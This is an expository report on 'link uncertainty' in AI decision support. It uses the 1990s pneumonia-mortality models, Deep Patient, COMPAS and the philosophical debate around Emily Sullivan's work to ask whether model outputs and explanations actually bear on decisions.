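# Link uncertainty in AI decision support: when the reasons offered may not bear on the decision

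## What it means for support and decision to come apart

Link uncertainty is doubt about whether the support for a decision is connected with that decision. In AI decision support, a system's output (a score, label, recommendation or text) informs a decision that a person or institution makes, such as whether to admit a patient or grant parole. Support is anything offered in favour of the decision, such as the output itself, an explanation of it, a set of test results or a written rationale. The term comes from the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who used it more narrowly for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to its target, the thing in the world that the model is about. Applying the term to decisions stretches her meaning. The stretch is easiest to see in a case that Sullivan also uses, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

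### The pneumonia project

A group centred on the University of Pittsburgh wanted to lower the cost of care by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of building a predictive model from patient records, including a neural network, a rule learner and logistic regression. The records covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, with 46 facts about each, from age and asthma to blood tests and chest X-rays. About 11% died. The group built its models on 9,847 of the records and kept the other 4,352 for testing.

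The test matched the intended use fairly well. Each model selected a fraction of the patients as likely survivors, and the group counted how many of those died. Among the tenth that a model rated safest, about 435 people, no more than about two died. Among the safest three tenths, under 1.5% died. The eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other throughout, so close that distinguishing logistic regression from any one of the others would have taken a test on between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients.

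The neural network did better than logistic regression by another measure, AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which discusses the earlier project that Caruana had taken part in, reports that networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02. That advantage still made the network a strong candidate for a clinical trial, but the group decided against using it.

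A rule put them off. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program that produced such rules. It generated many rules of the form "if these findings, then low risk" (one example covers patients under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level). A second program chose among them, weighting the error of wrongly labelling a patient low risk up to 80 times as heavily as the opposite mistake. With the weight at 30, the chosen rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of those died, which is the 1% rate the project's clinicians had asked for.

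Caruana and colleagues report that, on one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Because doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract from the project, adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing and get to a doctor sooner. It presents the whole explanation more cautiously, as what doctors thought likely when the group showed them the rule.

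The group reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural network had found it too. They could have repaired that fault, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not read the network to find others. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive care, for example, the network might have steered doctors towards sending them home. The group therefore went forward with logistic regression, which also contained the asthma pattern, but as a single weight whose sign anyone could change.

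The claim that the network learned the asthma pattern is still an inference. Caruana and colleagues call it certain, but Caruana (2017) writes only "probably" in slides for a talk. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, knows of nobody who applied explanation techniques to the network itself. There is stronger evidence that the pattern exists in the patient records. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a new kind of readable model, which adds up a separate risk curve for each finding, to the 14,199 patients, and asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s group had not noticed those two patterns, although it had readable models to examine.

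All of this assumes, as Cooper and colleagues state openly, that a patient with a very low chance of dying when treated in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They needed this assumption because their database held only hospital patients. A trial that randomly sent patients home or to a ward would provide the ideal data, but they rejected it as unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home. They proposed instead to randomise the clinicians, giving the decision aid to some and not others, and to see whether more patients went home without coming to harm.

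An example with invented numbers shows why this assumption matters. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when treated in hospital, compared with 10% of those without asthma, and that 20% of those with asthma would die if treated at home. A model built from hospital records will predict lower risk for patients with asthma, and this will be accurate for those treated in hospital. Of the next 1,000 asthma patients treated there, about 50 will die, as predicted. But if doctors act on the low risk score and send 1,000 such patients home, the expected number of deaths is 0.20 × 1,000 = 200, compared with 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 in hospital.

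The model compares two groups of people in one place, 5% against 10%. The doctor needs to compare two places for one group, 5% against 20%, and the 20% appears nowhere in the data. More records of the same sort would only pin down the 5% more exactly. (In the real models asthma was one finding among dozens. It would have nudged a patient's score down without settling it, and the harm would have fallen mostly on patients near the cut-off.)

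### From the target to the written justification

Several things have to fit together between a patient's arrival and the note a doctor later writes in the file: the target, data about it, a model built from the data, the model's output for this patient, perhaps an explanation of the output, the doctor's decision, and finally a written justification. The pneumonia project illustrates this chain.

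The target was the patient's risk if sent home, but the data recorded deaths in hospital. This was the largest gap between the two. Anyone who left the hospital alive counted as a survivor, even if they died the following week. There were also smaller gaps. The findings in the database were the most abnormal values from a patient's first 48 hours on the ward, some of which would not have been available to a doctor deciding whether to admit the patient. The database also coded both normal and missing values as zero.

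The link from data to model was sound, as far as the test on 4,352 patients could show. The link from model to output involves choosing words for the classes. Ambrosino and colleagues had set out to sort patients into "outpatient therapy" and "admit". Because their records covered only inpatients, they renamed the classes "low risk" and "high risk" and explained why. If they had kept the old labels, a doctor would have seen a recommendation for which the data gave no direct evidence.

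A rule is more or less its own explanation, but a neural network needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. Examples include a heat map over an X-ray or a ranking of the findings that counted most. Such an explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output. Not every explanation needs to be faithful. Sullivan gives the example of Amazon's shopping recommendations, which come with notes that people who bought this item also bought that one. If the purpose of these notes is to win trust or sell more goods, they can succeed without accurately describing how the recommender works.

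The last link in the chain is the person who makes the decision. A doctor may follow the score, overrule it or never open it, and the note in the file may or may not give the doctor's actual reasons. One broken link is enough to undermine the support for a decision. In the pneumonia project, the break was between the target and the data, so it existed before anyone had trained a model. Several other kinds of break also begin outside the model.

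### Evidential links and causal links

Support can be linked to a decision in two ways. The link is evidential when the support gives good reason for the decision, and causal when the support helped bring the decision about, so that without it the decision might have been different. People who ask for an explanation often want an evidential link. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, points out that someone who asks why a bank's system turned down their credit card application wants a justification in terms of reasons, and that a purely causal account would not satisfy them.

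A risk score can cause a decision without supporting it, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a doctor might read "low risk", trust it and send an asthma patient home. The score caused that decision but was a bad reason for it. A colleague might admit a woman of 84 because the ward admits everyone over 80, then open a well-tested risk score, find "high risk" and copy it into the file. That score is a good reason to admit her, but it played no part in the decision.

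These failures need different remedies. Evidence about how patients fare at home would help the first doctor. The second doctor's decision happens to be right, and such evidence would not correct the note, which will mislead anyone who audits the ward by suggesting that the score guides admissions there. To check whether it does, an auditor would have to remove or change the score and see whether admissions change.

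The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) provides an older vocabulary for the evidential link. It divides an argument into a claim, the data offered for it, and a warrant, the general statement that justifies the step from the data to the claim. For example, the step from "Harry was born in Bermuda" to "Harry is a British subject" needs the warrant that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The warrant has backing, here the nationality statutes, and exceptions, such as a child whose parents were both foreigners.

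In the pneumonia case, the model gives a patient a low score, and the claim is that this patient can safely go home. That step needs the warrant that patients with low scores are safe at home. But the test on 4,352 inpatients backs a different warrant, that such patients seldom die *in hospital*. The assumption about home treatment was meant to connect the two, but it fails for patients with asthma.

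In Toulmin's terms, an evidential link is a true warrant with the right kind of backing. Using these terms is useful because someone has to write the warrant out, which immediately reveals the problem with the pneumonia model. Toulmin's scheme does not cover the causal link, since every part of an argument can be good even if the argument influenced nobody.

### Opacity

The rule in the asthma story fits on one line, so nobody was misled by not knowing how it worked. Opacity is therefore a separate problem, and it needs a strict definition to keep the two distinct. Opacity is a person's lack of knowledge of the steps or elements by which a system gets from input to output.

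*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) is the standard source for the definition of epistemic opacity. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature the person is. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, which run too fast and through too many steps for any human to follow. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person. Which elements are relevant also depends on the person, since one mathematician may need to see a proof step spelled out that another finds trivial.

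Later writers mostly sort opacity by its source. According to Facchini and Termine's summary in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (2022), Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning identifies three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale at which people apply them. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Wood and Rebera think "illiteracy" is too narrow a word, because even an expert may be unable to understand a model that is very large or that developers replace before anyone has finished reviewing it. In their view, large language models are opaque in principle as well as in practice. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) extends the list to eight sources and argues that the best remedy depends on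 which source is causing the opacity.

In a 2020 paper, Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency: knowing the algorithm in the abstract, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run on a particular machine. A programmer might have all the code and still be unable to say why a given run produced the result it did.

Müller classifies opacity by who does not know what the system does. Opacity is shallow when the person affected does not know but the institution could find out, as with many bank decisions. In the standard black-box case, the analysts do not know either. Opacity is deep when the analysts could not possibly know, as with anonymous data, because nobody can say today what some future method will extract from a dataset, alone or combined with another.

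Müller also quotes Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's revision of Humphreys's definition, in which the person cannot survey the steps of the *justification*. This makes the definition much broader. The justification for sending a patient home includes the assumption about home treatment, so a doctor who had studied every line of the model could still face an opaque process in the revised sense. The revised sense may well be closer to what people care about, but it makes it impossible to ask whether a transparent model can have a broken link, because the definition already contains part of the answer. The question stays open under the strict sense, and most of the cases come from the pneumonia work.

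The exception is a readable model with a sound link. The Pneumonia Severity Index, a score that adds up findings such as age and vital signs, is a fair candidate. Healio's *Computerized pneumonia severity index identifies patients at low risk for death* (2021) reports a test of a computerised version on 297,498 adults seen in the emergency departments of 117 US veterans' hospitals. Hospitals admitted 60% of them, so the test included many who went home, and it counted all deaths within 30 days, in or out of hospital.

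| | Sound link | Broken link |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque model** | The neural network, when the question is which admitted patients will die in hospital | The same network, when the question is who can safely go home |
| **Readable model** | The Pneumonia Severity Index, when the question is which emergency patients are at low risk of death | The asthma rule, when the question is who can safely go home |

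Both cells in the top row contain the same model, with nothing changed inside the network, but whether its link is sound depends on the target. Soundness is also a matter of degree. The patients in the veterans' study were 95% men, and because doctors had chosen which of them to send home, even this check cannot show how the admitted patients would have fared at home.

Sullivan invents a case for the top left cell. A company sells a cancer-risk model, HRisk+, which doctors use to choose patients for extra screening. The model is opaque in two of the ways Burrell lists, because its workings are secret and too complex to follow anyway. The link still holds. One of the model's inputs is the patient's zip code, which bears on the risk because the neighbourhood stands on an old toxic waste site.

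### Where the term comes from

Sullivan introduced link uncertainty in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, a paper in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. The paper asks whether scientists can understand a phenomenon using a model whose workings they cannot see, and argues that evidence about the link matters more than opacity does. In the later chapter on values, Sullivan applies the term to the pneumonia network and places the uncertainty in the assumption about home treatment. Sullivan (2022), in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, describes the error more exactly. The network had found a real empirical link, but it did not represent the target of interest.

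Facchini and Termine describe a related idea, link opacity, as one of three forms of opacity. The first form, access opacity, is limited knowledge of a system's structure and functioning, which is close to the strict sense above. Semantic opacity means that people cannot attach a meaning to what the system has stored or to the inferences it makes. Link opacity arises in scientific research when a model provides too little of the information needed to explain, predict and control the phenomenon being studied. For a biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease, a simple decision tree and a deep neural network may have equal link opacity, since neither helps explain the mechanism. None of the three forms is necessary or sufficient for another, though one can contribute to another. Facchini and Termine note in a footnote that link opacity resembles Sullivan's link uncertainty, and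 the phrase was already in their earlier preprint, *Towards a Taxonomy of Pragmatic Opacity* (2021).

Their account of one variety, causal opacity, fits the pneumonia case closely. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they distinguish the question "what if I see x?" from "what if I do x?" and note that machine-learning systems usually address only the first. A doctor can use a model of hospital deaths to predict how an admitted patient with asthma will fare, but deciding whether to send that patient home requires knowing what would happen if the patient were sent home.

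Sullivan's use of link uncertainty already comes close to decisions, because the target in the pneumonia chapter is which patients to admit. But it concerns how a model relates to its target, not whether the doctor acted on the score or whether the note in the file gives the doctor's real grounds. This report extends the term to cover those doubts also. Link uncertainty about a decision is doubt about whether the support justifies the decision, or whether it played any part in producing it. Link opacity does not cover them either, since Facchini and Termine define it for models of phenomena in scientific research.

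## The view that evidence about the link matters more than opacity

Many philosophers of science think that simple models give more understanding than complicated ones, because a scientist can see how a simple model works and which of its parts make a difference. If they are right, a scientist who switches to a deep neural network gains better predictions but loses some understanding. Such a network passes data through many layers of simple calculations, using numerical weights set during training, and nobody can follow the result step by step. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main limit on understanding is link uncertainty in her original sense, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than the model's opacity.

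### Details that can stay hidden

Sullivan's argument starts with a programming example. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and a program can compute it in two common ways. A recursive program treats the factorial of 4 as 4 times the factorial of 3, the factorial of 3 as 3 times the factorial of 2, and so on until it reaches 1, and only then does the multiplications. An iterative program keeps a running product and multiplies it by 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. Both return the same number, so a climate scientist whose model uses factorials can explain a climate pattern without knowing which method the programmer chose.

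Sullivan calls this an implementation black box, meaning that a person knows what a step achieves but not how the machine carries it out. The hidden details matter for questions about the program but not for questions about the climate. For example, an engineer who needs to inspect the calculation halfway through has a reason to choose the iterative version.

This view has a limit, because how much a person loses when a process is hidden depends partly on what they already know about the subject. At the highest level of black box, a person knows only what goes in and what comes out. Someone who has never heard of factorials learns very little from watching 4 go in and 24 come out, while someone who knows what factorials are loses nothing by not seeing the steps.

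### Schelling's checkerboard

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model to help explain why so many populations are segregated by race. Anyone can run it with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. The coins start in random places, with some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the player moves it to the nearest empty square, repeating this until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated even though the rule represents people who would accept being in a local minority. A coin with eight neighbours, for example, stays put if three of them match it.

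Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation, which identifies a possible cause of something. Schelling asked whether segregation *could* arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. If the coins stand for people and the empty squares for vacant houses, the model shows that it could. A how-actually explanation has to identify the real causes of something, such as segregation in Chicago. For the model to provide one, there must be evidence that preferences of this kind drive where people in real cities move.

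According to Sullivan, when Schelling published his checkerboard model, nobody had evidence linking it to real segregation. The geographer W. A. V. Clark tested the model against real populations about twenty years later and found limited support for it. If Clark had found that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would have explained none of it, even though its rules would have been the same.

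Schelling's model of segregation is about as transparent as a model can be, yet for two decades it could not explain segregation in any actual city. Transparency is therefore not enough for understanding. The explanation rests on the overall pattern rather than on every detail of a run, and that pattern recurs even though the order of moves differs each time and nobody can predict where a particular coin will end up. Once there is evidence that people have the mild preferences the model assumes, the model is still needed to explain how those preferences produce such stark segregation.

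### Three networks with the same opacity

Sullivan's argument extends to neural networks only if they are not black boxes at the highest level. Their builders choose the input data, the number of layers, the calculation each unit performs and the training procedure, and they test the finished network on new examples. They do not know why training settled on particular weights, of which there may be hundreds of millions, but they can often find out which broad features a network relies on. If a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that counted most, shows that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, anyone can reject the network without examining its weights.

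Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. The first, by Esteva and colleagues (2017), classifies photographs of skin as melanoma or harmless moles, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Its link to the target is strong because doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance bears on whether it is cancerous, and appearance is their main reason for ordering a biopsy. The training images showed mostly white skin, so the link holds only for part of the population.

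*Deep Patient* has a weaker link. Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) turned each patient record from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York into a long list of numbers, mostly counts of how often each diagnosis, drug, procedure and laboratory test appeared. They then blanked out random parts of the records of about 700,000 patients and trained a three-layer network to fill the gaps, so that it learned to summarise any patient in 500 numbers. Separate classifiers used such summaries, made from records up to the end of 2013, to predict which of 78 diseases doctors would newly diagnose in 2014.

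On 76,214 patients kept aside for testing, the average AUC was 0.773, compared with 0.659 for classifiers that used the raw records. The AUC for schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, was 0.853. Sullivan cites the 15% gain in accuracy, but accuracy makes the results look better than they are here. Most patients never develop most diseases, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would usually be right. The F-score, which combines the share of predicted cases that are real with the share of real cases the classifier catches, rose from 0.084 to 0.181 out of a possible 1.

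One of the model's failures was diabetes without complications, which ought to be easy to predict. The AUC stayed below 0.600, where 0.5 is chance. Miotto and colleagues attribute this partly to having counted laboratory tests without recording the results. Routine check-ups include the tests for diabetes, so the number of tests is a poor indicator of who has it. Sullivan infers that the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, which would link it to what doctors do and only indirectly to how disease develops.

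Joel Dudley, one of Deep Patient's developers, said of such models, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks Deep Patient still gives a how-possibly explanation. It shows that one model can predict many different diseases from medical records alone, and it suggests patterns for researchers to investigate. It cannot explain why a particular patient fell ill, which she attributes to the lack of evidence about those patterns.

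The third network has the weakest link. Wang and Kosinski (2018) trained it on photographs of white Americans from dating websites, where users had stated their sexual orientation. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it could tell which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski offered this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth shapes both sexual orientation and the face. But saliency maps showed that the network relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. The high score is evidence of a link between dating photographs and the orientation people state on dating sites, but it is hardly evidence for the theory.

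If opacity determined how much understanding a network could give, these three networks should give about the same amount. Sullivan thinks they clearly do not, and that the evidence for the link explains the difference. This is a good argument against the claim that opacity *alone* limits understanding, but it does not show that opacity is harmless. Researchers discovered that the third network's link was missing by examining, however roughly, what the network used. In the melanoma case, a sceptic could also credit the understanding to dermatology and say that the network adds only predictions. Sullivan replies that the network can help doctors explain why a mole needs a biopsy and may reveal new visual signs, though the second benefit depends on someone being able to identify those signs. Räz and Beisbart, Tamir and Shech, and Jensen (2026, *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*) have all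 disputed parts of her account. Sullivan has since extended the comparison with Schelling in *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023), which treats scientific machine-learning models in general as highly idealised toy models.

### What lowers link uncertainty

Most of the evidence supporting the melanoma network came from existing medical science. Where less is already known, researchers have to gather new evidence. For Deep Patient, Sullivan suggests clinical trials, studies that follow patients over many years, and further statistical models that test whether the same patterns appear. What evidence is enough depends on the question and the standards of the field. A claim about causes usually needs new empirical research, but checking with several models may be enough for a claim about a strong correlation.

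Sullivan's slides for a talk, *Link Uncertainty and ML*, add better labelling of the data. One of her examples elsewhere is a study of American police stops by Pierson and colleagues (2020), whose archives recorded each driver's race as the officer perceived it. Pierson and colleagues suggested that a third person could judge from the licence photograph instead. (Which label is better depends on the question, since an officer who discriminates presumably acts on the race he perceives.)

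Agreement between methods is especially useful when nobody can check the target directly. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) build on Sullivan's work to ask when astronomers can trust an opaque method. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio dishes around the world, collects such sparse data that many very different images would fit them. Its astronomers construct images by several methods and compare the results. They trust the ring in these images because the methods favour it, but treat the bright spots on the ring as artefacts because they shift with the method and its settings.

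Doboszewski and Elder turn this practice into conditions for machine learning. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should track any bias their own choices introduce. They should first test the method on something they have already studied by other means. If they then use it on anything else, its results should agree with those of independent methods. The danger appears in cosmology, where Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022) trained a network that could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from a single galaxy but failed on galaxies from a different simulation.

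Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence when they share an assumption. PRIMO, a newer imaging method trained on simulations of black holes, produced a sharper picture of the one in the galaxy M87 from the telescope's 2017 data. Its developers had set the black hole's mass in the simulations partly from the telescope's 2019 estimate, which came from the same 2017 data, so any resemblance between PRIMO's picture and the earlier image is weaker confirmation than it looks. The close agreement among the eight pneumonia models was no evidence about treatment at home, because they were all trained on data from hospital patients.

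### Higher stakes need more evidence

This leaves open how much evidence is enough. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, takes an answer from an older debate about inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Philosophers such as Richard Rudner and Heather Douglas have argued that scientists should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

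Sullivan applies this to the link between model and target. Accepting that faces reveal sexual orientation would revive physiognomy, the reading of character from faces, which people have used to justify racism and eugenics. Gay people already face discrimination in much of the world. The hypothesis therefore needs more support than an ordinary scientific claim, even setting aside the evidence against it.

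Researchers have to extract a network's features with explanation methods, most of which Sullivan concedes can mislead to some degree. Saliency maps, for instance, can look the same for different classes. When an error would be serious, researchers also need better assurance that the features they extracted are the ones the network used, even if a more reliable method takes far more computing power. This qualifies her earlier paper considerably, because opacity becomes a bigger obstacle as the stakes rise, although evidence about the link still matters more.

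One could object that stakes affect what it is wise to do but not how well anyone understands. Sullivan assumes the inductive-risk argument and does not try to settle this dispute. The dispute matters less for decisions, because both sides can agree that the consequences of error bear on whether to act, for example on how high a risk score must be before a doctor admits a patient.

### The same zip code before a doctor and a judge

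In her chapter on values, Sullivan compares her imagined cancer model, HRisk+, with COMPAS, a real tool that estimates whether an offender will commit further crimes. Northpointe (now Equivant), a private company, developed COMPAS, and American courts have used it in sentencing and parole decisions. Critics have accused it of racial bias and of relying on features such as zip code. Sullivan supposes that both models use zip code, and that people who live near the old toxic waste site are also more likely to be arrested because of how police patrol there.

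A doctor who offers a patient extra screening can explain that people from the patient's area get this cancer more often. Medical decisions often rest on patterns in groups, and the patient has little reason to object. If a judge denies parole because people from the prisoner's area reoffend more often, the prisoner can object that what matters is what *he* would do, not what other people do. Sullivan uses identical twins to sharpen the contrast. A doctor may reasonably choose a treatment because it worked for the patient's twin, but a judge may not sentence someone for what their twin did.

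She argues that a judge's explanation needs more than a statistical pattern. It must connect the pattern to morally relevant facts about the person and to standards of fairness and justice. She does not conclude that a judge must never use the zip code as evidence. American judges also may not base sentencing or parole on race or on proxies for it, and a zip code can easily be such a proxy.

The zip code example changes two things at once. The toxic site causes cancer, whereas the policing raises the chance of *arrest*. If the parole decision depends on whether the prisoner will commit another crime, arrests are a poor measure of that, and the judge has worse evidence than the doctor. The twin example avoids this problem and shows that the moral point does not depend on a weak link. A twin's behaviour could be excellent evidence, better than anything else in the file, and punishing someone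 for it would still be wrong.

The line between medicine and law is less clear, because a decision's effect on the person may matter more than the field it is made in. HRisk+ is used to offer people extra screening or a place in a trial. If a hospital used the same score to refuse a scarce treatment to everyone from one neighbourhood, a patient could make much the same complaint as the prisoner.

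Sullivan describes COMPAS as opaque in the same two ways as HRisk+. Doboszewski and Elder, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, note that although COMPAS is secret, its documentation suggests it is not too complex to follow. That would strengthen the comparison, because the explanation would then fail for the less opaque of the two models.

### From understanding to deciding

Sullivan never argues that a well-supported link is enough to justify a decision. A footnote in her 2022 article distinguishes explaining a phenomenon from explaining a model to justify a decision, and a note in the inductive-risk paper sets deployment aside. Anyone who applies her argument to decisions has to check each premise separately.

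The point about implementation applies here almost unchanged. The implementation details of a factorial program are no more useful to a patient choosing between two treatments than to a climate scientist.

The premise that people can know a model's main features needs further development. Knowing which features matter in general may be enough to understand melanoma, but a prisoner wants to know which facts counted in his own case, and whether race was among them. Doboszewski and Elder see little need for interpretable models in black hole imaging when independent methods can check the results. They think there are good reasons to prefer interpretable models in the COMPAS case, because opacity makes it hard to tell whether a decision was fair and because the person affected may have a right to know.

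The premise about missing evidence also applies to decisions, with some changes. A decision based on a claim about the world lacks support if nobody has evidence for that claim. The evidence also has to concern what would happen under each option, which the pneumonia models did not show. But a decision may need less than understanding does in other ways. A count of laboratory tests does not explain why people fall ill, yet a hospital might use it to choose whom to invite for a check-up, provided that the count predicts illness and doctors keep ordering tests as before.

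Even a perfect link does not settle the decision. Suppose HRisk+ correctly gives a woman a 3% chance of developing a certain cancer within ten years. Whether she should have a yearly scan depends on how many tumours the scan catches early, how often it raises false alarms, what treatment could achieve, and how she weighs years of worry against a small chance of living longer, so two doctors who accept the 3% could still reasonably give different advice.

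That extra argument has to come from values and duties, which play a different role here than in inductive risk. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* (2025) describes Douglas as holding that values should not act directly as reasons when scientists interpret evidence or accept theories, but may do so in choices such as whether to experiment on live animals. In Sullivan's argument about inductive risk, values help to set how much evidence a claim needs. In a parole hearing, fairness is itself a reason for or against the decision. If a judge has excellent evidence that a prisoner's twin reoffended, a larger study of twins would not answer the objection that it is unfair to hold this against the prisoner.

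## The view that opacity itself stands in the way

Even if understanding depends on evidence about the link, people may have to look inside a model to get that evidence. Räz and Beisbart raise this objection in a reply to Sullivan's 2022 article. They do not dispute her claim that scientists can understand something in the world through a model only if the model is suitably linked to it. They reject her further claim that scientists can do this without understanding neural networks any better than they do now.

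### Why a neural network is unlike a factorial program

A climate scientist can ignore how a program computes factorials because everyone already knows what a factorial is. Räz and Beisbart reply that nobody has comparable knowledge of what a neural network computes. Their example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Some networks label over 99% of the test images correctly. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. No short rule gives the right digit for every image, as one does for the factorial of any whole number. Researchers also have no short description of how the network itself will label images, and they sometimes cannot predict how a slight change to an image will affect the label.

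The comparison with Schelling's checkerboard has the same weakness. Schelling chose the rule that moves the coins, and anyone can reason about what it will do. A network's rules come from training and involve too many numbers for a person to reason about.

Besides drawing these analogies, Sullivan says that researchers know enough about a network's broad features, partly from saliency maps. Räz and Beisbart answer that a saliency map describes one image at a time. It measures how much the output would change if the pixels of that image changed slightly, and a very similar image may have a quite different map. So although a map can reveal that a network relies on snow to recognise wolves, a hundred sensible-looking maps do not guarantee that the network is sound.

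Their other evidence is a puzzle about why neural networks work. Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on several image collections after shuffling the labels so that they had nothing to do with the pictures. The networks still learned the training labels, which they could do only by memorising them. Yet similar networks trained on the true labels also do well on new images, so they must have learned more than a list. The usual theories of statistical learning could not explain the difference, and in 2021 Zhang and colleagues still described a full mathematical explanation as a challenge. Räz and Beisbart conclude that since nobody knows why networks succeed, some may succeed for the wrong reasons, by using accidental features of the data. They suggest that a theorem limiting how badly a network could do on new cases would make this less likely.

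They give the pneumonia model as an example of success for the wrong reasons, but their remedy, a theorem about new cases, would not have helped there. Such a theorem needs assumptions about where the new cases come from, normally that they come from the same source as the training data. The asthma pattern held for new *hospital* patients, so a theorem about hospital patients could have made the network appear sound.

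One might object that reliance on accidental features is just link uncertainty in Sullivan's sense. Räz and Beisbart reply that link uncertainty and opacity cannot be cleanly separated. Someone who finds out which features a network uses learns about the network and, if they know the subject, also gains evidence about the link. This is their best argument, and Sullivan's own example of the sexual-orientation network supports it.

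### When a prediction explains something

The scope of the objection depends on what "understanding" means. Explanatory understanding is knowing why something is so. Objectual understanding is grasping how the parts of a subject are connected, even if only by correlation. Räz and Beisbart find Sullivan's claim plausible for objectual understanding but false for explanatory understanding, which is the kind she seems to have in mind. They also doubt that Deep Patient gives even a how-possibly explanation, because it shows only that disease can be predicted, not what might cause it.

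Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, works out what explanatory understanding would require. One example is a set of 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues (2021) trained to forecast the weather with almost no meteorology built in. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather model. Suppose that a scientist uses such a network to predict a storm. The prediction amounts to an argument with two premises:

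1. The weather now has certain features.
2. Later weather depends on present weather in the way that the network computes.

It follows that there will be a storm. This argument explains the storm only if its second premise contains something like a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism. It might, but a scientist who only knows how to train and run the network cannot tell. An ordinary weather simulation doesn't raise this doubt, because its programmers put the equations of fluid motion into it.

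Scientists have occasionally found a law in a neural network. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained one on the orbits of the planets and then extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws.

Beisbart is nonetheless more conciliatory than the earlier reply, and allows that scientists can learn about causes by using a model whose inner steps they have not followed. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) ran a machine-learning model of the world's temperature with and without human influence on the climate, and it reproduced the observed warming only when they included that influence. If the model represents the climate accurately, this is evidence that people cause at least some of the warming. Scientists can draw that conclusion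 without following the model's inner steps, but someone has to show that the model is accurate.

Much of this matters less to a doctor than to a scientist. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient or send them home often doesn't need to know why patients die, as long as the predictions for both options are good. The worry about success for the wrong reasons still applies to doctors, because a network that relies on an incidental pattern in its data may fail on the next patient.

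### Two ways for a link to fail

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, find Sullivan's term "link uncertainty" ambiguous. A link can fail empirically, when too little evidence connects the model to its target, or representationally, when the data or the model stand for something other than the intended target. The pneumonia network failed in the second way. More testing on similar records can supply missing evidence, but spotting a failure of representation requires background knowledge of how the data came about.

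Shech and Tamir also argue that researchers can understand a phenomenon better by studying a network's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, to see how the network organises the relevant information. They grant that some details never matter, such as whether someone draws a map in red or blue ink. Other details, such as which places on the map connect, can matter, though not for every purpose.

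Sullivan accepts the two kinds of failure but denies that details divide into kinds in this way. In her view, a detail is relevant or irrelevant only *to a target*. The language a program is written in is irrelevant to the disease the program predicts. But some languages guard against certain crashes, so the language is central to understanding how the system will behave in a working hospital. She makes a similar point about a program that draws a subway map. The map must show correctly which stations connect, but it makes no difference to the traveller whether the program works this out with a picture or in mathematical notation.

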